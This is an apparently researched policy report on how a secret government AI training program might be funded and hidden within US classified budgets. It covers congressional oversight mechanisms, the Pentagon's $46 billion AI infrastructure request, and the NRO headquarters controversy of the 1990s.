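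Estimates of the purchase price vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put it at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. That is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, which includes electricity for cooling. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia gave $50 billion to $60 billion on an earnings call. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein thought Nvidia probably had in mind future, more expensive generations of chips.

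Companies can spread the cost of a site over its life in their accounts, but a federal agency that buys one generally needs appropriations to cover the contracts when it signs them. The cost could still be spread over the construction period, since the sites Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. Over three years, a $38 billion site would cost about $12.7 billion a year. The Pentagon has openly requested about $46 billion for AI computing in fiscal 2027, somewhat more than the price of one such site.

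### The ratios

The table below compares each cost with the 2027 requests for the NIP and MIP together, $131.9 billion, and with the $58.7 billion requested for classified Pentagon research. The percentages show only scale. Agencies have already assigned this money to satellites, aircraft, analysts and other uses, so none of it is spare money for an AI program.

| AI cost | Amount, in billions of dollars | Share of NIP plus MIP | Share of classified research |
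|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's research computing, one year | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Largest single run, projected for 2027 | 1 or more | 0.8% or more | 1.7% or more |
| Site of 100 megawatts, one year | 1.1 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | 5 | 4% | 9% |
| Chips for a Grok 3-sized run, bought | 6 | 5% | 10% |
| One-gigawatt site, average yearly cost | 8.5 | 6% | 14% |
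| One-gigawatt site, purchase price | 38 | 29% | 65% |
| Anthropic's computing at its late-2026 rate, one year | 40 | 30% | 68% |
| Meta's planned investment, 2026 | up to 145 | up to 110% | up to 247% |
| Four largest firms' planned investment, 2026 | about 725 | 550% | 1,235% |

Ordinary yearly changes in the classified budget totals are large enough to hide the costs in the table's upper rows. From fiscal 2023 to 2026 the NIP rose by $4.8 billion, fell by $3.2 billion and rose by $4.8 billion again. The MIP moved by $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Someone who saw only the published totals could not spot a $1 billion training run, and even OpenAI's entire 2024 spending on research computing would look like a normal year's growth. A gigawatt site, at $12.7 billion a year for three years, would be more than double the NIP's usual yearly change. If the NIP stayed at $81.9 billion, other intelligence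 programs would have to give up about 15 percent of their money to pay for it.

The 2027 requests would leave more room elsewhere. The MIP would grow by $19.1 billion over what Congress appropriated for 2026, the Air Force and Space Force classified budgets by $19.8 billion, and classified research by $21.5 billion. These totals overlap, so some of the same increase may be counted in all three. Twenty billion dollars would buy about half of a gigawatt site. The growth is not a sign of a hidden AI program, since secret satellites and aircraft could explain it equally well. The Space Force alone accounts for more than half of the increase in the Air Force and Space Force row.

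Legislators who can read the classified annexes would see amounts for individual programs, where a few hundred million dollars is easier to find. But they could learn little from the amount alone about what the money buys. A $600 million line for "data processing" could pay for a training run or for ordinary servers and software.

### What the companies are spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. That total covers buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, some of them unrelated to AI. Meta alone planned up to $145 billion, more than the administration wants for the NIP and MIP combined. Epoch AI estimated that the largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion in the first three months of the year. The trend pointed to $770 billion for all of 2026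 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater data center to cost more than $100 billion once complete, about three-quarters of the combined 2027 requests for the NIP and MIP. To match one of these companies site for site, a secret program would need Congress to raise the classified budgets far above anything in the table of published totals. Every member would see the increase in the topline.

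The government would not need to match the companies' spending to get a very capable system. Epoch AI has argued that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers. It estimated that OpenAI's disclosed power capacity is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. Much of the companies' spending goes to serving customers, and a program with a few thousand users could avoid most of that expense. But a smaller program would depend more on methods and models that those companies had already paid to develop.

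### How large a national project could be

At the other extreme, Berg and Ho's July 2025 estimate is for a government that spends at Apollo's peak rate, 0.8 percent of the economy, or $244 billion a year. The Manhattan Project peaked at half that share, or about $122 billion a year today. The Manhattan rate equals 92 percent of the combined 2027 requests for the NIP and MIP, and the Apollo rate equals 185 percent. Three years at the Apollo rate would cost $732 billion, more than five years of both intelligence programs at the requested level.

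They calculated the size of the training run in two ways. In one, they started from the budget and assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80 percent going to hardware and each year's chips delivering 30 percent more computing per dollar than the previous year's. If the project ran all of the chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their capacity, it could perform about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

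The other calculation started from chips that US companies were expected to buy anyway. Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales, took the US share of the world's AI computing, and assumed that the government would gather nearly all of it into one project. This gave the 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their final figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two results. They estimated that pooling the country's chips would allow a training run of a given size about a year earlier, even with no extra money.

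Both methods assume that chips keep improving and that suppliers can deliver them. Berg and Ho noted that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for such a project, could also cut off the supply of chips. A sudden government order could push up prices. Developers also scale up in stages, because each large run needs smaller trial runs first, and more money cannot shorten that sequence much. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than its developers had expected.

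Company spending has since passed the assumed level. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of the economy in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, up from 0.7 percent before the AI boom. That is well above Apollo's peak share. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about three times the Apollo rate, although some of it goes to sites abroad or to things other than AI. Spending at Apollo's level would no longer distinguish a national project from private industry.

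The training run Berg and Ho described is still far larger than those of private companies, because it would use nearly all the country's chips to train one model. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected the largest training run of 2027 to use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, less than a tenth of Berg and Ho's 27 million. It also expected Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee, to hold the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. The record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would take another two and a half years to grow from Colossus 2's capacity to the equivalent of 27 million H100s.

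To reach that scale sooner, a government would have to take over most of the computing that American companies already own or have on order. Those companies would have to stop or shrink their services, and their customers and investors would notice within days. If the government bought chips instead, it would need several times the current combined budget of the NIP and MIP, and it would have to compete with the companies that buy most of the supply.

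## How secret spending passes through Congress

Suppose an intelligence agency wants $600 million in fiscal 2027, about the price of a run the size of Grok 3's, to train an AI model in secret. Its request would go through budget officials, committee staff, committee members and finally every voting member of Congress, and each group would see a different part of it.

### From the agency's request to the vote

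The agency's budget office writes the first version of the request, well over a year before the money is due. The director of national intelligence adds it to the National Intelligence Program, or the secretary of defense adds it to the Military Intelligence Program, and the White House budget office reviews the result. The oversight committees normally see nothing until the president sends the budget to Congress, which for fiscal 2027 happened in the spring of 2026.

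Agencies submit justification books with the budget to explain each program's aims, past spending and plans. The Pentagon publishes the open volumes, and the classified volumes go to the oversight committees. In August 2013 *The Washington Post* published parts of a 178-page summary of that year's intelligence request, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The summary showed how $52.6 billion would be divided among the agencies, with $14.7 billion for the CIA, and discussed their goals, staffing and shortcomings. A committee aide who reads such a book can learn that a program exists, what it costs and what the agency wants it for. But the agency chooses the wording, and it could list the $600 million as a separate project or fold it into a larger effort to modernize analysts' tools.

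The aide also has to recognize what the entry means. The intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees each employ a few dozen people at most, and the spending bill they check exceeds $1 trillion. Most of them know budgets, law or military affairs better than machine learning. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff, until it closed the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has added scientists since 2019, though intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits.

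Congress can also receive budget details late. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee credits the executive branch with only "modest improvement" in sending them on time. It complains that the Pentagon asked for authority to sign some multiyear contracts in a list of corrections sent months after the main request. Busy staff usually start with programs that have failed before or whose costs have jumped, so a new project with a dull title and a price of a few hundred million dollars could pass without anyone asking how many chips it needs.

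Members hold hearings on secret programs in closed session, and they may write the bill in private too. The House defense subcommittee scheduled a closed meeting on 11 June 2026 to work through its 2027 bill, according to Traders Union's *House Appropriations Committee releases FY27 defense spending bill*. The full committee approved the bill 34 to 27, along party lines, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Senate appropriators released their version on the night of 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee, had not announced whether it would meet to debate the bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

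The bill that members vote on contains very little detail. The draft text of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) provides $56,052,343,000 for the pay of active-duty soldiers as a single sum, and defense bills treat most accounts the same way. The CIA's pension fund, at $514 million, is one of the few intelligence items in the open text of a defense spending bill. The breakdown by program is in the committee's report and, for secret programs, in the classified annex. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* states that directions to the department in the reports "should be complied with". The yearly intelligence authorization law goes further by making a classified schedule of amounts legally binding.

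| Stage | Who sees it | Existence | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and White House review | Executive officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justification books | Committee members and cleared staff | Yes, if the program has its own entry | Yes, if the program has its own entry | In the agency's words |
| Classified annex | Committees, and other members who go to read it | Often, sometimes under a code name | Usually | A title or a short instruction |
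| Public bill and floor vote | All members and the public | No | Only as part of a much larger total | No |
| Contracts and payments | The agency, its contractors and, if they ask, committee staff | Yes | Yes | Partly |

For a waived special access program, only the committees' chairs and ranking members may see the details at the second and third stages. Even for an ordinary secret program, a few aides hold most of what Congress knows, and they may change jobs before the program produces anything.

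### Open budget lines with secret contents

Agencies can also place secret money inside an account that looks ordinary. The largest example is the pass-through, about $52 billion in the Air Force's 2027 request that will go to other agencies. The practice dates from the Cold War, when the government kept secret the existence of its spy satellite agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, and needed another account to hold its funding. For years, the Air Force's procurement budget has contained a very large line called "Selected Activities".

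The pass-through conceals from most members and the public who gets the money and what it buys, though anyone can see that a large share of the Air Force budget never reaches the Air Force. The appropriations committees can identify the recipients from their annexes. Chips for a Grok 3-sized training run would cost about $6 billion, less than an eighth of the pass-through, but the committees' staff would still need some explanation for an increase that large.

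Congress adds classified money to public budget lines. In November 2026, Senate appropriators recommended more than $7 billion for National Security Space Launch, the program that buys rocket launches for military and spy satellites. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that $2.1 billion of this is a "classified adjustment". The money is probably for satellites. Every senator can see the adjustment and its size, but almost none can tell from the public documents what it buys. The same amount would pay for about three training runs the size of Grok 3's, at the lower cost estimate.

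Some budget lines are vague without being classified. In June 2026 the White House sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion, mostly to cover the war in Iran and replace munitions. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) noted that the request included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" without specifying which capabilities the money would fund. Lackey, whose company sells AI planning software to the military, was arguing for a dedicated AI line. He also wrote that commands mostly buy such software with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training exercises and repairs. A program that licensed a company's model could therefore be one service contract among thousands.

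### How few members read the annex

Any member may read the annex, but few do. Congress does not routinely publish how many, though reporters have occasionally found out. In August 2006 *The Boston Globe* reported that nearly all House members had passed up the chance to read that year's classified intelligence bill before the House approved it, 327 to 96. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize war with Iraq, members could read a 92-page intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons in two guarded vaults on Capitol Hill. Aides who looked after the copies told *The Washington Post* that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary.

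Both counts are old, and members may behave differently now, but their reasons for staying away have not changed much. A member usually has to go in person to read and leave any notes behind, and can't ask an outside expert what the entries mean. Busy legislators gain little from reading secrets they can't mention in a speech, and some have said they prefer to stay free to discuss what they learn from newspapers.

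Sometimes members don't know there is anything to read. In 2011 the Justice Department gave the intelligence committees a short classified paper on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and asked them to make it available to all members before a vote to renew the law behind the program. The Senate committee told other senators about it. The House committee did not tell other representatives, and many voted without knowing the paper existed. Officials could later claim, accurately, that they had disclosed the program to Congress. The same could happen with a frontier AI program, where the annex entry might be one line long and the important facts would be technical.

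### Moving money after the vote

Once the president signs the bill, the White House budget office releases money to the agencies in installments, and they sign contracts. Agencies normally have one year to commit operations money, two years for research money, three for procurement money and five for military construction money. They then have five more years to pay bills on contracts they have already signed. A large program can therefore draw on several years' appropriations at once, and unspent balances can build up. Both make the program's size harder to follow from any one annex.

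An agency that wants to spend money differently from what Congress approved often has to ask Congress first. In recent years the Pentagon has been able to shift roughly $10 million to $15 million into a budget line without prior approval. For larger shifts, it sends a written request to the armed services and appropriations committees, and to the intelligence committees if the money is for intelligence. It must normally notify them before starting a new program, whatever the amount. Transfers between accounts have a yearly ceiling ($6 billion in fiscal 2024), must serve an unforeseen and more urgent military need, and may not pay for anything Congress has refused to fund.

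To assemble $600 million from transfers too small to need approval, an agency would have to make 40 to 60 of them, each to a different budget line. The comptroller's office would notice, and the committees probably would too, because they receive regular reports on such changes. But the requirement to get approval for larger transfers rests partly on custom. In March 2019 the Pentagon shifted $1 billion to border barriers even though the leaders of the House committees objected. They could retaliate only by reducing how much the Pentagon was allowed to transfer in later years.

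An agency can avoid reprogramming by changing what it buys within a single budget line. For example, an agency with a $600 million "data processing" line can buy AI chips instead of ordinary servers without moving money between lines. The committees would have a right to object only if the purchase amounted to a new program or broke an instruction in the annex. An aide who asked for a list of purchases would quickly find out about the chips, but the agency has little reason to provide the list unasked.

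### The Pentagon's request for $46 billion

The Trump administration has openly asked for more computing power than a modest secret program would need. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), dated 21 April, requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The Pentagon says its AI chips now sit in scattered clusters that offices bought as they needed them. It wants government-owned computing that several agencies can share, with regional centers at home and overseas, smaller units in containers for troops in the field, and a "strategic training core", which is almost certainly for training AI models.

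The overview describes the whole sum in one paragraph. It specifies five fireboats for $273 million but not how many chips, sites or megawatts $46 billion would buy. The slide text in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) does not mention the item, although one page covers drones, which would get $53.6 billion.

Press accounts have divided the money into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centers and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The amounts match the budget tables, but the labels are not quite accurate.

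| Request, in billions of dollars | Account | Title of the budget line | What the documents describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.5 | Procurement, Office of the Secretary | Major Equipment, OSD | Secure data centers, plus the first chips and supercomputers in them |
| 12.3 | Operations, Defense Information Systems Agency | Defense Information Systems Agency | Nothing specific to this share |
| 4.2 | Procurement, Defense Information Systems Agency | Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Nothing specific to this share |
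| 2.4 (separate item) | Research, Office of the Secretary | Multi-Domain Joint Operations | "Disruptive capabilities", with details at a higher classification |

The $29.5 billion pays for buildings as well as chips. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Pentagon calls this part the "AI Arsenal" and plans several hardened data centers that meet the standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The $12.3 billion is for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, and is in an account that normally pays for services and running costs. It is unclear whether this money will pay for data centers. It may be for renting computing from companies, since the overview also mentions facilities that contractors own and operate.

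Only the $4.2 billion, 9 percent of the total, is in a line whose title mentions AI, so a search of line titles for "artificial intelligence" would miss most of the largest AI purchase the Pentagon has ever proposed. The $29.5 billion is in "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense), a line it shares with a $1 billion request to start an investment fund. Readers could learn almost nothing about the program from that title, but in this case they can find the other AI money because the Pentagon published a table that ties each line to its program.

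The Pentagon therefore disclosed the program's existence and size but withheld part of its purpose. Any member of Congress can learn that the Pentagon wants a training core, but nobody outside the executive branch can tell from these papers which models it would train, on what data, or for which agencies. An official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support the whole federal government, which could include intelligence agencies. Less is public about "AI-Enabled Deterrence." The $2.4 billion figure is disclosed, but the title could describe a cyberweapon, a targeting system, a defense against other countries' AI, or something else.

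The administration made this request openly, which counts against assuming that a president would automatically hide spending on this scale. Hiding it would have been impractical, since $46 billion equals about 60 percent of the entire NIP for 2026, and no annex could have included that much without drawing attention. The administration also seems to have wanted credit for building the infrastructure, since it had publicly promised in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to expand the country's AI infrastructure.

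An open purchase could still make a later secret training run much cheaper. If half of the $29.5 billion went to computing hardware, it would buy about 330,000 H100 chips at the price Berg and Ho used, enough to finish a Grok 3-sized run in about six weeks. Once the department owned the chips, a secret run would need only staff, data and electricity, which managers could pay for from operations money. Congress would have approved the machines in public, and no budget rule would require a new line each time the department ran a different model on them. Unless the Pentagon set the run up as a new special access program, which requires notice, legislators would have to ask to learn about it.

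### Why the route through reconciliation matters

The administration asked Congress to pass the $46 billion and the $2.4 billion through reconciliation, as part of a $350 billion package, instead of including them in its regular request. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*, the $4.2 billion line received no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026, and its column for regular appropriations is blank.

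Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, in which the House and Senate give certain committees an amount to spend. For defense money, the armed services committees write the language, and the budget committees combine it with other committees' work into one bill. The Senate can pass that bill with 51 votes after no more than 20 hours of debate. The appropriations committees, whose staff normally go through the Pentagon's request line by line, have no formal role.

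The resulting text can be brief. The 2025 reconciliation law, which gave defense roughly $150 billion, included $250 million for "the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort". A senator who read the whole law would learn how much the command was getting but little about how it would spend the money. More detail came after the vote. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* notes that the Pentagon reportedly sent an updated plan for the remaining money in February 2026, more than seven months after the law passed. Agencies have until September 2029 to commit most of the money.

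Conditions are also harder to attach to a reconciliation bill. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. In June 2025 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that a proposed penalty for late Pentagon spending plans did not comply. The Byrd rule does not apply to yearly appropriations bills. The Senate's 2027 bill, for example, would restrict money for contracts awarded without competition, after the Space Force gave SpaceX two awards worth a combined $6.45 billion. Appropriators could likewise withhold money until they received a chip count or a list of planned training runs.

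MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon has defended reconciliation as a flexible way to make large, one-time investments. That argument is reasonable for constructing a building but weaker for the AI request as a whole, because chips become outdated within a few years and $12.3 billion of the request is in an operations account, where costs tend to recur.

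None of this shows that the administration chose reconciliation to avoid questions about AI. It asked for missiles, fighter jets and barracks repairs in the same package, and the obvious attraction of reconciliation was that Republicans could pass the bill without Democratic votes. Whatever the motive, the members who, with their staff, have the most practice in questioning a $46 billion request would have had no vote on it in committee.

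### How Congress responded

Appropriators in both parties' leadership saw early that funding defense through reconciliation was a problem, though they worried mainly about weapons. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. They argued that purchases which recur every year belong in annual bills, not in a separate process with its own timetable and committees. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Concerned With ‘Risky’ Reconciliation Approach To Fund Munitions, F-35 Plans* reports that they were particularly concerned about missiles and fighter jets. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) describes senators' doubts in June about relying on reconciliation.

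The House's reconciliation plan was much smaller than the request. In July Republicans proposed $60 billion for defense, and the House adopted the budget resolution containing it by two votes (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Spending most of that on AI infrastructure would have left little for munitions, which the Iran war had depleted. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the midterm elections in November, when Democrats won control of both chambers.

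On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion defense package "IMMEDIATELY", before the new Congress takes over in January. Rainey's *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called that amount the minimum. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". According to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), he thought a smaller bill might still pass if it dealt with the budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* reports that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, saw no path for any defense reconciliation bill.

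Senate appropriators saved part of the package in their November bill by moving nearly $69 billion of it into regular appropriations, which the committee can examine every year. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the bill includes three items the administration had sought through reconciliation: $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. If all three came out of the $69 billion, about $13 billion was left for everything else, including $3 billion for drones. Even the full $13 billion would have covered less than a third of the Pentagon's AI infrastructure request.

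Golden Dome shows how much a program can lose by relying on reconciliation. The administration put $17.1 billion for it in the reconciliation package and only $400 million in the regular request. The committee warned that this reliance "threatens" the program's success, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. Golden Dome still fared better than AI infrastructure, which had no money in the regular request for the committee to build on.

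By late November 2026, Congress had not provided the $46 billion. It had passed none of the regular spending bills by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level, and such laws normally bar the Pentagon from starting new programs. In principle, Republicans could still fund the AI request through a reconciliation bill before January, but Coons said Congress was "out of time". After that, the Pentagon could ask again in its 2028 budget, when a Democratic majority would control the committees and could examine each line.

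Those committees may find it harder to question the companies that would build the system. Defense Daily reports that in November Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to work with the White House on their responses. The White House would therefore learn of a committee's question before the committee had an answer. A contractor is often the easiest place to check what a vague budget line buys, because it knows how many chips it has delivered and where.

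## The National Reconnaissance Office's headquarters and its unspent billions

Congress has already had one dispute over a large secret site in a company's name. In the early 1990s the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites, put up a headquarters of about a million square feet near Dulles airport in Virginia, on land that belonged on paper to Rockwell International, a defense contractor. The project cost about $310 million. President Clinton declassified it in August 1994, after auditors from the Senate Intelligence Committee worked out its cost. A year later, newspapers reported that the agency had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money, and the estimate eventually rose to about $3.8 billion.

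The oversight committees knew all along what the NRO did and that it was constructing a building. The argument was about how much the NRO was spending and how much money it had left. The senators who complained were cleared to read the agency's entire budget.

### A building that senators had asked for

Until 1992 the NRO was a loose federation of three programs, run by the Air Force in Los Angeles and by the CIA and the Navy around Washington. They competed to build the best satellites, but studies in the late 1980s and early 1990s concluded that keeping them apart wasted more than the competition was worth. *Westfields—Separating Facts from Flamboyant Headlines* (Moreno, 2015), a history that the NRO published and that defends its conduct, is the fullest account from the agency's side. According to Moreno, the Senate Intelligence Committee pressed the agency to bring everyone together,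 and Martin Faga, the director from 1989 to 1993, would have preferred not to put up a new building at all.

Congress approved $30 million for fiscal 1990 to start the reorganization in temporary offices. In September 1990 Faga wrote to the committees that the agency intended to buy land and that its master plan allowed for up to 1.3 million square feet in three phases. Two months later Rockwell bought 68 acres for the agency in Westfields, a commercial development. Roger Marsh, the project's manager, remembered paying roughly $8.25 per square foot, which would put the cost of the land at about $24 million.

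The plan then grew in steps. The Air Force program did not want to leave California, so the agency began with two towers. It added a third in 1991 and, after an outside panel recommended moving everyone, a fourth in 1992. Each step was a modest addition to something the committees already knew about. The agency never asked Congress to approve the whole complex at a total price.

### Why the agency used Rockwell's name

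The government did not admit that the NRO existed until September 1992. Federal agencies normally build offices through the General Services Administration or the Pentagon's military construction program. Both require the tenant to be identified, and Marsh said his team could find no way to put a secret tenant through either process. The NRO instead used special contracting powers held by the director of central intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community.

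A Rockwell subsidiary became what Marsh called the agency's face to the world. It worked with real estate agents, signed leases, bought the land and hired builders, and the NRO reimbursed its costs. Rockwell earned a fee on the staff who managed the construction, but not on the construction itself. It paid property tax like any other owner, and the sign at the site bore its name.

The arrangement hid the NRO from outsiders, but it also removed officials who would otherwise have checked the plans. No government landlord asked how much space each employee needed, and the project did not appear in any military construction budget. James Woolsey, the director of central intelligence, admitted that he had not known the detailed cost until the summer of 1994. He first visited the site a few days before testifying about it. Faga had visited once in his years as NRO director.

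The government removed the reason for the secrecy when it acknowledged the agency, but the building stayed classified for almost two more years. According to Dennis DeConcini, the Arizona Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, Woolsey wanted to keep it classified for another 18 months.

### A headquarters among the running costs

Intelligence agencies divided their budget requests into three categories. The base was the money an agency needed to keep doing what it already did. Ongoing initiatives were improvements Congress had already approved, and new initiatives were those it had yet to approve. Jimmie Hill, the NRO's deputy director, told senators that an office building did not add to the country's ability to collect intelligence, so the agency put its headquarters in the base. It was included in a support line that also covered travel, supplies, training and vehicles.

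The CIA and NSA, by contrast, had listed new buildings separately. In the 1980s, the CIA showed an extension to its headquarters as its own project, with a budget and a picture of the building. Woolsey left the format to the head of each agency, and the NRO kept its old one.

Senator Howard Metzenbaum, an Ohio Democrat, said he had heard that the NRO had not kept a separate budget for the headquarters, even for its own use. When the committee's auditors asked for the cost year by year, officials struggled to compile the figures. Those officials would have had trouble giving Congress a running total even if they had wanted to.

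### How the Senate's auditors found the price

In 1993 DeConcini and John Warner, a Virginia Republican and the committee's vice chairman, asked their staff to survey every building the intelligence agencies used. A small audit team began work in November and turned its full attention to the NRO's headquarters in late April 1994. Senator Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, believed the team had only two members. On 26 July the team briefed Warner, who was at first the only senator in the room. He saw no total cost or size in the committee's records and had the staff draft a letter demanding both.

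Moreno adds a second account, from a 1998 article in *George* magazine. Art Grant, a member of the committee's staff, drove past the site on his way to Dulles in January 1994 and told DeConcini about it. Grant already knew from a briefing that there were four buildings on that road, but the article reported that their size astonished him. The two accounts are consistent, since the survey had started two months before his trip.

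On 4 August the senators asked for the project to be declassified, and on 8 August the White House agreed. The Senate committee held an open hearing on 10 August, and the House Intelligence Committee held one the next day. By then the agency had owned the land for nearly four years, and the towers were standing. Warner told the witnesses that nobody was going to tear any buildings down.

### What the documents show

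Some of the first public statements were wrong. Metzenbaum told reporters on 8 August that he and the rest of the committee had known nothing about the project, and Senator Bob Kerrey, a Nebraska Democrat, corrected him at the same press conference. Warner said at the hearing that reports of Congress knowing nothing were "simply not true". DeConcini had accused the agency at the press conference of trying to avoid disclosing the cost. At the hearing he conceded that it had told the committee of its plan to build, and said the committee had fully supported bringing the staff together, but he complained that the information had arrived in pieces, most of them incomplete or inconsistent.

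The transcript, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), lets readers check that complaint against what the agency had sent.

| Date | What the Senate committee received | What it showed about cost |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Letter with a master plan for up to 1.3 million square feet | Price of the land only |
| Early 1992 | Budget request describing three towers and 800,000 square feet | No separate figure |
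| Spring 1992 | Written answers to the committee's questions | Partial estimates that add up to $402.9 million for fiscal 1993 to 1995 |
| November 1992 | Staff briefing on four towers and about 1.06 million square feet | $175 per square foot, or $186 million, with furniture and some other costs left out |
| 1993 | Budget request describing four buildings and a million square feet | No separate figure |
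| May or June 1994 | Charts for the auditors | $347 million |
| 8 August 1994 | Public announcement | $310 million |

The committee therefore knew the floor area. In the Senate debate on 12 August, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994), DeConcini listed what the committee had known, including the location in northern Virginia, the four buildings and the million square feet. He said it had never known "at any time, in any form" that the price could reach $347 million.

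That claim is overstated. Jeffrey Harris, who had become the NRO's director in May, pointed out that two of the agency's 1992 answers totaled $402.9 million, and Woolsey read the same answers as a little over $450 million. Anyone who had added them up would have had a higher figure than the auditors'. But six months later the NRO gave the committee's staff a figure that worked out to less than half as much, and DeConcini said the committee then received no more cost information for about a year. An aide who checked the file in 1993 would have found two totals more than $200 million apart, with no explanation of the difference.

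Even the final price was uncertain for a few days. The agency had budgeted $347 million, but Woolsey said it now expected to spend $310 million. About $50 million of that was for computers, copiers, furniture and other equipment, which building costs usually exclude.

Members of the House committee rejected the charge of concealment. Its chairman, Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, said the agency had not tried to hide the project's existence from Congress. Larry Combest, a Texas Republican, called the accusation false and blamed senators for not paying attention to their committee work. Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington State, thought DeConcini was pursuing a vendetta against Woolsey. DeConcini and Woolsey had clashed over the satellite budget and over the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested that February for spying for Moscow. Glickman and Dicks belonged to the same party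 as DeConcini, so party loyalty does not explain the split.

The two committees may also have had different documents. The agency sent each answer only to the committee that had asked the question, so neither automatically saw what the other had learned. DeConcini allowed that the House might have known the full price and approved it. Dicks defended the agency but agreed with the senators about its accounts, saying that if the NRO had listed its spending line by line, as he had already advised, senators could not have claimed ignorance.

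### Did the agency mean to hide the cost?

Harris said his agency, the NRO, should have shown the building's budget separately and in full, but that it had never intentionally hidden the data. There is evidence for the second claim. An investigation found 22 letters that Faga had written to the committees about the project. Faga, who had worked for the House committee, said he wrote them to leave a record because legislators "all think they understand real estate". The Senate auditors' draft report noted that the agency had never refused to answer a question about the building. Warner responded that the agency had always given narrow answers to narrow questions.

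DeConcini replied, fairly, that his staff had searched the transcripts of the closed hearings and found that Faga had never mentioned the building to the senators in person. Hill had mentioned it once, in two lines. Members hear what is said at a hearing, but a letter to their committee is filed and read by a few aides. Both men were probably right about what had happened, and the agency had met its duty to inform Congress in the way least likely to get a senator's attention.

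The agency's defense is weakest on its last budget request before the audit. In the 1994 intelligence bill, House and Senate negotiators had told agencies to give complete details of every program, including what was in the base. The NRO's next request still kept the headquarters in the base without giving a figure for it. Hill explained that his staff took "programs" to mean satellites. Marsh, who managed the project, said he did not think he had ever seen the instruction. He told the senators that the agency had clearly been negligent. An intelligence agency today could read a similar instruction about "AI programs" just as narrowly by treating a cluster of chips as equipment rather than a program.

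Warner and Marsh also drew opposite conclusions from the 1991 intelligence bill. Warner said the agency had broken a condition in the negotiators' report on the bill, under which the NRO needed the committees' prior approval to acquire land and facilities. Marsh argued that the legislation permitted the project, since it let the agency contract directly for its facilities and told it to leave room for expansion. The agency had told the committees about the land and waited for money each year, and it took the appropriations as approval, but senators wanted to approve the project itself, with its price stated.

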